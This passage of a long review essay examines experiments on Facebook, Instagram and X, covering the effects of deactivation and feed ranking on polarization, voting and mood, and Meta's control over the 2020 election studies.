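The estimates for affective polarization are small but not trivial. The benchmark used for the feed experiments is an increase of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. By that measure, leaving Facebook for five weeks reversed about a year and a half of the national trend (0.031 ÷ 0.021 ≈ 1.5), and the upper end of the interval is nearly three years. A year and a half would be a lot for five weeks, but it is only about 3.5% of the total growth between 1978 and 2020. Allcott and colleagues conclude that any contribution from Facebook is either small or builds up over more than five weeks.

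The 2018 finding on policy opinions also did not reappear in 2020. Issue polarization fell by 0.10 SD in the 2018 trial, well outside the range consistent with the 2020 data. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people encounter political messages everywhere during a presidential election, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

Leaving had almost no average effect on whether people considered the election legitimate, although it increased heavier Facebook users' confidence in the election. People in the treatment group got their accounts back the day after the vote, so the trial cannot show how the "Stop the Steal" posts of the following weeks affected those who saw them.

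### The disputed Trump-vote estimate

The researchers coded a reported vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. The average is therefore Trump's lead over Biden among participants. Leaving Facebook changed it by −0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. This could happen if 1.3% of participants switched from Trump to Biden, or if 2.6% stayed at home instead of voting for Trump. (The paper describes these as percentages of Trump voters, but the arithmetic gives percentages of the whole sample.)

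Taken alone, the Trump result is significant (P = 0.015). But the researchers had preregistered a correction for multiple tests, a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It gives each result a Q-value, the lowest expected share of false positives among discoveries at which that result would count as a discovery. The Trump result had a Q-value of 0.076, so it did not meet their threshold of 0.05. Allcott and colleagues therefore report that leaving Facebook "may have" reduced the vote for Trump, and that the effect would be large enough to matter in a close election.

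In *The Incoherence of Science Reform*, the political scientist Kevin Munger finds it absurd that the most ambitious study of social media yet was "underpowered to detect changing the results of a US Presidential election". He blames a clash between two sensible habits, measuring many outcomes and correcting for multiple tests. Once researchers have paid for a huge trial, an extra survey question costs almost nothing, so a team of nearly three dozen people will want to add many. But every outcome they preregister makes the correction stricter for the others. Munger would prefer to treat an unprecedented experiment as exploration, in which evidence gradually shifts people's beliefs.

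There is a good case for the threshold all the same, and Munger accepts that such rules arose because researchers were publishing too many false alarms. The trial had eight primary outcomes on each of two platforms. If leaving had affected none of the 16, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would have a P-value of 0.015 or lower is:

1 − 0.985¹⁶ ≈ 21%

A claim that Facebook helped Trump would have been the project's headline result. If the researchers had relaxed their rule for it after seeing the data, readers could not have known how many other results they had relaxed it for.

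The main reason the trial could not settle the matter is its sample size, not the correction. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.05 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, a trial needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8, or about 0.36 points for a one-point change in Trump's lead. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, the trial would have needed about 8.6 times as many people, or about 170,000 participants, even without the correction.

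Other evidence gives the estimate some support. About 20% of the control group voted differently from how they had said they would at the start, so some people's choices were still open to change. Dropout from the surveys does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers discarded the most extreme answers from the treatment group until the two groups' response rates matched, the interval still excluded zero. In the 2018 trial, leaving Facebook also reduced support for Republican candidates, though again not quite significantly (P = 0.06, or 0.08 after correction).

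But people's opinion of Trump barely moved. It fell by 0.013 SD, and based on the usual relationship between opinion and votes, Allcott and colleagues would expect that to reduce Trump's lead by about 0.8 points, less than a third of the 2.6-point estimate. Political ads are also an unlikely explanation, because removing all of them from Facebook in the companion experiment did not produce a similar result. The effect on votes therefore seems unresolved and, if real, is probably smaller than 2.6 points. The turnout result is a much stronger null, because its interval is centred close to zero.

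### Effects on mood

Participants also reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Only the Facebook effect was significant after correction for multiple testing (for Instagram, P = 0.016, Q = 0.139). Allcott and colleagues published the final version of this analysis in November 2026 with the same two estimates.

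The 0.060 SD improvement from leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. Leaving is free, so the improvement may be worth having, but it is far smaller than many critics of social media would expect.

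Leaving Instagram may have helped young women more than the average participant. It improved mood by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and the evidence that the effect differed by age and sex was borderline (p = 0.062). For Facebook, the improvements were larger among people over 35.

People who left Instagram did not spend less time on their phones, so any benefit probably came from replacing Instagram with other apps rather than from spending more time offline. The election does not seem to explain the improvement, since people who were more engaged in politics did not benefit significantly more.

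Allcott and colleagues also applied the methods of most earlier research to the same participants, comparing heavier users with lighter ones and the same people at different times. The resulting estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. Hundreds of papers have relied on such comparisons. Earlier experiments avoided this problem, but most were too small to give precise estimates. In seven of them, the confidence interval was on average 4.6 times as wide as the one for Facebook in 2020, and the estimates ranged from 0.02 SD to 0.47 SD.

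Asking people to cut down on social media without paying them to leave seems to achieve little. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments, with more than 870 young adults in total, in which researchers told some participants to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The limits did not improve mental health, but most participants who were given one exceeded it. The result could therefore mean either that using social media less has no benefit or that the participants did not cut down enough.

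### Trials in other countries

Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, offered French Facebook users €80 to stay away during the 2022 presidential election. They randomly assigned 1,117 of 2,246 volunteers to leave for about three weeks. About half of those who left also received four messages of advice, such as to check information against other sources, but the messages had no lasting benefit. Compared with the control group, those assigned to leave without the messages reported slightly better well-being (0.05 SD) and knew less about political news (−0.07 SD). Their knowledge of sport and entertainment news did not change, nor did polarization.

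This trial shows that without a company's logs, researchers may not know how many participants stayed off the platform. A survey firm checked whether accounts were inactive and sent reminders, but kept no record of how many people had gone back. Midway through the trial, only 35 to 38% of those assigned to leave said they had not looked at their Facebook feed at all. Arceneaux and colleagues therefore report only the effect of being assigned to leave, which probably understates the effect of leaving.

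They also pooled their results with those of earlier deactivation trials. On average, leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.05 SD, reduced political knowledge by 0.09 SD and had almost no effect on polarization. These figures are approximate because they combine French estimates of the effect of being assigned to leave with American estimates of the effect of actually leaving. Another meta-analysis, described in PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, found that giving up social media had no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. The two findings may not conflict, since a true effect of 0.05 SD is easy to miss.

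The results on polarization may not hold where the main divisions are ethnic. Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, ran a randomised trial with 556 Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina in July 2019, during the week the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. The people who left Facebook reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The researchers had expected leaving to make people feel warmer towards other groups, because they would miss a week of angry argument.

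Later analysis suggested that this happened mainly among people living in areas dominated by one ethnic group. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they heard from anyone else, and without it they may have discussed the war only with people from their own group. But the researchers thought of this analysis after seeing the result, so it needed a separate test. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the trial in Cyprus and found no significant overall effect. The pattern involving people's offline contacts reappeared only among those who took part in 2021. The Bosnian result is therefore a reason to doubt that American findings apply everywhere, but it is not good evidence that leaving Facebook generally worsens ethnic relations.

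A much larger experiment is under way to measure the effect of reducing social media use for two weeks. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, which calls for more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries and data collection through 2026. *Nature* reviewed the methods and provisionally accepted the paper before the main trial began, so it will publish the results whether or not they are significant, provided that the researchers follow their plan and interpret the data soundly.

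### Who agrees to leave

Very few of the people Meta invited in 2020 ended up in the analysis.

| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Clicked on the invitation | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Agreed to take part and to leave | 52,821 | 51,955 |
| Analysed | 19,857 | 15,585 |

That is about one in 530 of the Facebook users invited and one in 170 of the Instagram users. The largest loss came at the first step, when most people ignored the invitation, as is usual in research. An even smaller share took part in the 2018 trial, 1,661 of the 1.9 million people who saw its advertisements.

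Participants in 2020 were more liberal and more engaged in civic life than other users. Weighting could correct for this, but not for how people felt about the platform. Someone who accepts $25 a week to leave Instagram may already be tired of it, and may feel better without it than an enthusiast would. In the 2018 trial, 39% of the people who named a price wanted at least $102 to leave Facebook for four weeks, so the trial could not measure the effect of leaving on those who valued Facebook most.

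This selection matters especially for the Trump estimate. Allcott and colleagues warn that nobody can extend it to the whole electorate without strong assumptions.

### Why leaving cannot isolate the algorithm

Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed along with friends' photographs, group discussions, event invitations, news links and advertisements. Any of these losses could explain a change in mood or knowledge. Arceneaux and colleagues call deactivation "a blunt instrument" partly for this reason. Effects can also cancel out. If ranking made people angrier while contact with friends made them calmer, leaving might not change their mood, but that would not show that the ranking was harmless.

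The apps people switch to add to the difficulty. Many participants who left Instagram moved to TikTok and YouTube, which also use algorithms to choose what people see. The Instagram trial therefore compared one set of apps with another, so it did not test the effect of living without ranking algorithms.

Comparing these trials with the feed experiments can narrow down why leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of the news. Switching to a chronological feed did not significantly change political knowledge, but removing reshared posts did reduce news knowledge, at least among participants. This suggests that people learn about the news on Facebook largely because their friends pass it on, and that the order of posts matters less. The inference is tentative because the experiments used different samples and somewhat different questions.

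Experiments that pay scattered individuals to leave also cannot show what would happen if everyone left at once, and people seem to feel very differently about the two. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that students wanted $59 to quit TikTok alone but would have paid $28 to have it shut down for everyone.

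## Meta's control over the 2020 studies and its emergency feed changes

The 2020 feed experiments and the larger deactivation trial both depended on Meta. The company recruited the participants, changed their feeds or closed their accounts, and held the records of their activity. It also had the most to lose from a damaging result, so the academics and Meta agreed on rules to stop the company from steering the findings. The rules did much of what they were meant to do, but they gave the academics no say over other changes Meta made to Facebook during the experiments.

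### Who decided what

Researchers inside Meta started the project in early 2020. Gary King and Nate Persily, the founders of Social Science One, recommended Stroud and Tucker to the company, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then invited other members of Social Science One, and nearly all of them accepted. Stroud and Tucker, rather than Meta, therefore chose most of the team, but they chose from a small circle of academics who already had links with the company.

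Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. The 2020 team refused that status, so it never had individual users' records on its own computers. Instead, it checked the code and sometimes watched over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran an analysis.

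The academics proposed the questions and designs. The agreement let Meta reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. But Michael Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who observed the project from June 2020, described a further limit. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that some academics wanted to invent new interventions that Facebook might later adopt, and Meta would not allow it. The experiments therefore removed or reduced things Facebook already did, and could not test whether a feed designed to lower hostility would have worked better.

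| Decision | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Stroud and Tucker chose the other 15 | Approached Stroud and Tucker, and supplied its own researchers |
| Money | Took no pay from Meta | Paid for the study |
| Designs | Proposed and selected them | Could refuse on legal, privacy or logistical grounds |
| Raw data on individuals | No access | Full control |
| Analysis | Chose the methods and checked the code | Handled the data |
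| Order of the papers | Agreed it jointly with Meta | Organised the discussion and recommended an order |
| Text | Lead authors had the final say | Contributed co-authors |
| Publication | Could publish unwelcome findings | Could object on privacy or legal grounds, but not because it disliked a result |
| Other changes to Facebook during the study | No say | Full control |

The studies had other safeguards. The team preregistered its plans and submitted them to ethics review. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results of the first papers until a few weeks before publication, and the academics hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. Other researchers can apply to use de-identified data from the studies through an archive at the University of Michigan. They can rerun the published analyses there but cannot check how Meta produced the data from its own logs.

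### "Independence by permission"

Wagner sat in on about 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with people on both sides and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. In a commentary published in *Science* with the first papers in July 2023, Wagner called the work "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking studies", but concluded that the project should not be a model for future collaborations because the academics' independence was "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) also quotes the commentary as saying that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

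These two judgements are compatible. Wagner did not find that Meta had altered results, and he thought the academics kept control of the analysis and framing. He objected that the academics had only the access Meta chose to give them, and often could not tell what else was available.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. In one incident that fits this description, the academics on one paper asked for network data, which show who follows whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic remarked that it would have been nice to have the data, and a Meta researcher replied that it would have been possible. Another team was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood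 each other. He did see Meta's researchers freely offer suggestions about methods.

The order of the papers is harder to judge. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Three of the first four papers were experiments with null results on attitudes, and many headlines reported that Facebook had not polarised America. But there were also ordinary reasons to start with the experiments, which required less merging of data sources and produced the causal evidence that leading journals favour. The academics agreed to the order. They could instead have begun with a broad account of what information circulated on Facebook, but that would have taken longer.

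Two more feed experiments, on political advertisements and untrustworthy sources, did not appear until 2026. Both also found no detectable effect on attitudes, which makes a deliberate plan look less likely, or at least less important. The order of publication probably influenced the first week of news coverage more than it influenced the overall findings. The delay may have done more harm, since Wagner thought in 2023 that the papers had already taken too long to lead to major changes before the 2024 election.

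Some of the project's weaknesses came from haste. The team got the opportunity in the spring of an election year and had to design, preregister and get ethical approval for everything by the autumn. Wagner would have preferred to start in January of the year before the election and run the same experiments at different points in the campaign. The team's rule against taking Meta's money also meant that the academics needed their own funds for research assistants and publicity. Not every university could afford this, and many researchers in other countries would not have the funds.

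### Meta's reading of the results

On the day the first papers appeared, Meta published *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, a post by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs (Clegg, 2023). Clegg wrote that the experiments fitted with earlier research, which had found little evidence that the main features of the company's platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarization, or that they have "meaningful effects" on people's political views and behavior. He acknowledged that the questions were "not fully settled". He also wrote that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence throughout, but their own observer did not think they were that independent.

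Meta wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. Stroud and Tucker also disputed its content. In a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in The Verge Today's *Facebook political views news feed algorithm studies*, Stroud said it was "not the statement we would make". Their own announcement said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes, but that nobody knew why. The change might have been too short, or the platforms might already have been around too long.

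Because Clegg used the word "alone," his claim about polarization disputes only the view that social media is the sole cause. Wagner told Hendrix that no serious researcher holds that view, so evidence against it is not news. The claim about "meaningful effects" is more substantial, but experiments lasting a few months could not measure effects that build up over years or across a whole community.

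Meta repeated the argument in 2024, when the deactivation results came out. Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, quote the company as saying that the findings again showed little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the trial's lead authors, denied that the findings cleared Meta and said the platforms might still "contribute to polarization in other ways over time". Hendrix and Barrett find the company's leaked internal documents far more compelling than the experiments. The documents are better evidence of what executives knew and which remedies they declined to use, but weaker evidence of how much Facebook changed people's opinions, because most internal studies of that effect had no randomised comparison.

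Like Meta, *Science* overstated the findings. It published its three papers under the cover line "Wired to Split", although none of the experiments had found that the feed divided people. Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticised this presentation. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (solomonmg, 2023) found that the papers supported neither the cover line nor Meta's claim to be free of blame.

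### The emergency changes to the feed

Around the 2020 election, while the experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voting. The paper on the chronological feed did not report these measures, and more than a year passed before a separate group of academics worked out how much they might matter.

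In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used another Meta dataset, which recorded how often users viewed links to news articles. They classified more than a thousand news outlets by reliability and tracked the share of views that went to untrustworthy ones. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, this share was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so for more than half of that time the control group seems to have seen less untrustworthy news than usual.

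Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the version of the ranked feed that Facebook was running at the time. They found 68.8% more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, which means the ranked feed had 40.9% less. Some of that reduction may have come from measures that Meta later withdrew, so the figure may overstate how much untrustworthy content Facebook's ranking normally removes.

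A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. It is only illustrative. The experiment lasted 91 days, and 51 of them fell on or after 3 November. Set the chronological feed's untrustworthy share at 100, so that the ranked feed's average was 59.1. Let *x* be what the ranked feed would have shown on an ordinary day, and suppose the measures cut this by 24% on each of the 51 days:

(40*x* + 51 × 0.76*x*) ÷ 91 ≈ 0.866*x*

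*x* ≈ 59.1 ÷ 0.866 ≈ 68

Without the measures, the gap would have been about 32% instead of 40.9%, so the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. To account for the whole gap, the measures would have had to cut the share by about 73% on those 51 days, three times the estimated drop.

The calculation assumes that the measures caused the whole drop, that participants' feeds changed as much as everyone else's, and that people saw about the same amount each day. It also assumes that the measures affected only the ranked feed. If Meta deleted a post or stopped people from resharing it, the post disappeared from chronological feeds too, and the gap between the two feeds might hardly have changed. The measures may also have achieved more than the 24% suggests because, as Bagchi and colleagues point out, false stories about the election may have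 surged.

The two studies also used different definitions of "untrustworthy". Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated as mixed, low or very low for factual reporting. They got similar results with ratings from another service, NewsGuard. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had flagged at least twice. A 24% fall on the first measure could therefore be larger or smaller on the second.

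*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer et al., 2024), a later paper by the partnership, shows how much the definition can matter. It followed every post that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, about 114,000 were false according to fact-checkers' ratings, but only about 16,000 of these (14%) also counted as coming from an untrustworthy source. The "untrustworthy" label applied only to Pages, groups and websites, and ordinary users had started 89% of the false posts.

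González-Bailón and colleagues, working from public sources, also give different dates for the first period of intense intervention, placing it between 9 October and 10 December, which covers 63 of the experiment's 91 days. If the 24% cut applied throughout that period, the same calculation gives a gap of about 29%. Views of widely shared false posts fell almost to zero just before the election, jumped the day after it, sank again in late November, and rose in December as Meta withdrew the measures. The pattern suggests the measures had a large effect, though nobody can cleanly separate that effect from changes in what people were posting.

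But the same paper reports that, as far as its authors could tell, Facebook's ordinary ranking policies did not change much during the election, and the emergency measures were mostly moderation decisions. One was a "virality circuit breaker", meant to slow posts that were spreading fast. Such measures could easily have affected both groups in the experiment. The authors could not settle this because Meta had not provided further details of the measures that the academics among them had requested.

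*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with a reply from the original authors. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the authors agreed readers should not apply their results to algorithms from outside the study period, but stood by their overall conclusions. They had compared the chronological feed with the one Facebook was using at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results.

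Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote an accompanying editorial, "Context matters in social media". He thought the paper needed no correction but wanted anyone who looked it up to learn of the concerns. "There's an election coming up, and we care about people citing this paper," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

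Whether Meta had concealed anything remains in dispute. The company told Thorp it had been forthcoming. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Both accounts may be right, because the researchers could have known that there were emergency measures without knowing what each one did or when it started. They needed those details to interpret their control group.

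The reply seems right about the experiment but less convincing about how people would read the paper. A randomised comparison remains valid when the control condition changes, because it still measures the difference between the two feeds as they were. But few readers of a paper on what "social media feed algorithms" do would think it describes one company's feed during an emergency. Meta's logs could help show how much the emergency measures contributed to the gap between the two groups. If the gap was already about 40% in the first two weeks, before the intense interventions began, the measures probably contributed little.

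The experiment detected no difference in attitudes between the two groups. If the measures reduced content from untrustworthy sources only in the ranked feed, the groups' exposure to such content differed more than it normally would, so the null result makes it less likely that this content explains much polarization in the short run. But the measures may also have held back inflammatory posts that Facebook's usual ranking would have promoted. The experiment would then have compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that was less inflammatory than usual, and could have missed a polarizing effect of the normal ranked feed.

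Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics had to register their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register, or even disclose, changes to the product they were studying. A company could in principle influence a study by improving its feed while researchers were watching, without touching the data or the text of the paper. Their letter offers no evidence that Meta did this in 2020, and the disputed election gave Meta an obvious reason to change its feed.

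### Data that outsiders could not check

An earlier Facebook project shows what can go wrong when researchers cannot see the raw records. Social Science One promised academics a large dataset on the links people viewed and shared, but they waited almost two years for it. In 2021, after several papers had used the data, it emerged that nearly half of the relevant users were missing. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount the episode in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* and find no sign that Facebook omitted them on purpose.

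The omission was related to how Facebook had classified users' political leanings, so it could bias research on politics, which many of the academics wanted to study. If Facebook had left half of its users out of the data at random, the estimates would have been less precise but still roughly right. Careful analysis could not have fixed the problem, because correct code gives a wrong answer when its data are incomplete. The 2020 team's code checks had the same limitation. Meta's researchers worked much more closely with that team, which should have made such a mistake easier to notice, but the academics could not count the users for themselves.

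The criticism of the 2020 experiment has this weakness too, because Bagchi and colleagues' 24% figure comes from link data that Meta supplied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers had nothing to check such data against. Facebook has not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody can use it to repeat the analysis for the 2024 election.

### Project Mercury

While the partnership was planning its deactivation trial, Meta was working on its own. US school districts suing Meta and other platforms described it in a court filing that became public in November 2025. Horwitz (2025) reported on the filing for Reuters in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. In 2020, under the code name Project Mercury, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the internal documents, people who left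 for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

The districts allege that Meta then ended the research without publishing it. By their account of the argument inside the company, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, Meta attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about social media. One researcher wrote privately that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another employee compared keeping quiet about it to the tobacco industry's conduct. Information for Practice's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* notes that the districts also allege Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

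Meta acknowledges that it stopped the study. Its spokesperson Andy Stone, quoted by LegalReader, called the study a pilot for a larger project. The pilot was meant to find a design that could overcome "expectation effects", in which people who believe Facebook is bad for them report feeling better once they leave it. Stone said Meta ended the pilot because it had failed to do this.

Expectation effects are a real problem because participants know whether they have left Facebook, so a trial cannot give half of them a placebo. The partnership's trial reduced the problem by having both groups leave for at least a week, and it still found a small improvement in mood. The 2018 trial, which did not do this, found a slightly larger one. Project Mercury's result agrees with the published evidence on the direction of the effect, though expectations may have exaggerated its size. That would have been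 a reason to publish the result with a warning or try a better design, but it does not explain why outsiders had to learn of the study from a lawsuit five years later. However, the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and a court has yet to weigh them against the rest.

The partnership's rules compare well with those of Project Mercury, which Meta could end because it owned the study. Under the partnership, Meta had given up the power to suppress the academics' findings, and their result on mood was published even though it was also unwelcome.

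### How honest studies can add up to a biased picture

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that a company can distort a whole field of research without falsifying any study. It can publish only its favourable internal results. It can fund or give data to academics whose methods and interests suit it, and leave them to work honestly. Their papers then appear in leading journals, which favour large samples and experiments, and some of these academics later become editors and reviewers. The company can also direct attention to users' behaviour and away from the design of its products.

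The first of these is easy to show with invented numbers. Suppose a feature lowers well-being by 0.05 SD, and a company runs many sound trials of it, each with a standard error of 0.05 SD. By chance, half of the trials will find less harm than there really is. In a bell curve, the lower half of the estimates lies on average about 0.8 standard errors below the centre. If the company publishes only that half, the average published effect is:

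0.05 − (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.01 SD

Each published trial would report its results accurately, but together they would show a fifth of the true harm. Preregistering each trial would not help unless the company also had to disclose the trials it never published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose at least which experiments they have run, even if the results stay private. Under such a rule, outsiders could have asked about Project Mercury in 2020.

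Choices about what to measure can have a similar effect. Researchers at Twitter, now X, tested whether user-written notes reduced engagement with misleading posts. They measured engagement after a note appeared and found a meaningful reduction. But most sharing happens before a note appears, and later research found no detectable effect on a post's overall spread. Both findings can be true, but a company has more reason to publicize the first.

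Some of the paper's examples from the 2020 partnership are less convincing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's researchers once treated benefits to well-being as significant at a 10% threshold, while the deactivation trial applied a stricter one to its estimate for the Trump vote. That estimate would have passed the looser test even after correction. But different people chose the two thresholds a decade apart, and academics controlled the analysis in the deactivation trial. The comparison shows that standards vary across the literature, but it gives little evidence of whether Meta influenced the standard used in this trial.

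The paper also treats the emergency measures as a secret departure from the study's registered plan, and compares them to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. The measures may have had much the same effect on the control group. But Facebook had announced at least some of them, and they applied to the whole platform, not just the people in the study.

Their evidence on undisclosed funding is suggestive at best. Meta's research website lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, while a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. These figures are not directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. The individual cases they report of academics failing to declare such ties are better evidence.

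A newer project illustrates their argument more clearly. Meta has agreed to share data on teenage users with four research teams through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. Journals will review the teams' plans in advance and promise to publish whatever the teams find. But the teams are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, engaged with or shared. Meta's internal research found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. If that material does harm, the outside teams could follow every rule of good practice and still be unable to detect the harm.

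One way to look for bias in the 2020 studies is to compare them with research that Meta had no part in. Deactivation trials in the United States in 2018 and in France in 2022 both ran without the company. Like the 2020 deactivation trial, they found a small improvement in well-being and no significant change in affective polarization. They also lasted only three or four weeks, so Meta's influence cannot be the only reason researchers use short trials. In the 2018 trial, however, people's opinions on policy became less partisan after they left Facebook, which did not happen in 2020. Still, a larger disagreement would be likely if Meta's involvement had badly distorted the 2020 trial.

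No such check exists for the experiments that changed Facebook's feed. Outsiders could pay people to leave Facebook, but only Meta could reorder the feed in the phone app or remove a source from it. In 2023, the company said it had no plans to allow another round of election research in 2024.

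## Experiments on X run without the company

Researchers can change what people see on X without the company's help by paying users to change a setting that X already offers, or by asking them to install a browser extension that rearranges the feed. Trials of both kinds have found political effects, but the experiments that Meta ran on Facebook's feed in 2020 did not.

### A setting anyone could change

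In 2023, X's users could choose between two tabs. "For you" showed a ranked feed that included posts from accounts the user did not follow, and "Following" showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to stay on one tab or the other. They did not need X's permission because users could already choose either tab. Staying on the assigned tab also became easier in January 2023, when, according to Fortune (2023), the website began reopening on whichever tab the user had last viewed.

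The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed. About seven weeks later, 4,965 completed a second survey. They earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing the second survey, whereas Meta's deactivation trial had offered $150.

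Before the trial, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The random assignment therefore created two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed shows the effect of turning ranking on. The same comparison among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed shows the effect of turning it off.

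Without X's logs, the researchers had to ask participants whether they had stuck to their assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Some participants also agreed, for extra money, to run a browser extension that recorded which tab they were using, and it showed 89% on the assigned one. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the trial, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

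The extension also saved the first 100 posts from each tab, so the researchers could compare what the two feeds showed the same person at the same time. They used an AI model, Llama 3, to label each post's political leaning and the type of account behind it. They also collected lists of the accounts followed by the 2,387 participants who shared their account names.

### Switching ranking on and off

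| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

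Turning ranking on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Their policy priorities shifted by 4.7 percentage points towards issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

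These intervals are wide, and two of them nearly reach zero. The best evidence is an index that combines all the questions on policy and current events, because it replaces many tests with one. The index rose by 0.12 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.21, p = 0.004).

Turning ranking off changed the same index by 0.017 SD (p = 0.453), which implies a standard error of about 0.023 SD and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If turning ranking off had undone the effect of turning it on, the change would have been about −0.12 SD, far outside that interval. This half of the trial also had three times as many people as the other, so a lack of data cannot explain the null result.

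Neither switch had a detectable effect on an index of partisanship and affective polarization. Turning ranking on changed the index by −0.004 SD. The trial therefore agrees with the Facebook experiments on affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues may change faster than political identities, which could take much longer than seven weeks.

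### How an effect could outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow, and that these accounts keep influencing them after they turn ranking off. Their data support several steps of this explanation.

The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%). It also contained more liberal posts, but by only one percentage point. Posts from political activists were more common in the ranked feed (27.3% against 21.5%), and posts from news organisations were far less common (11.3% against 26.7%).

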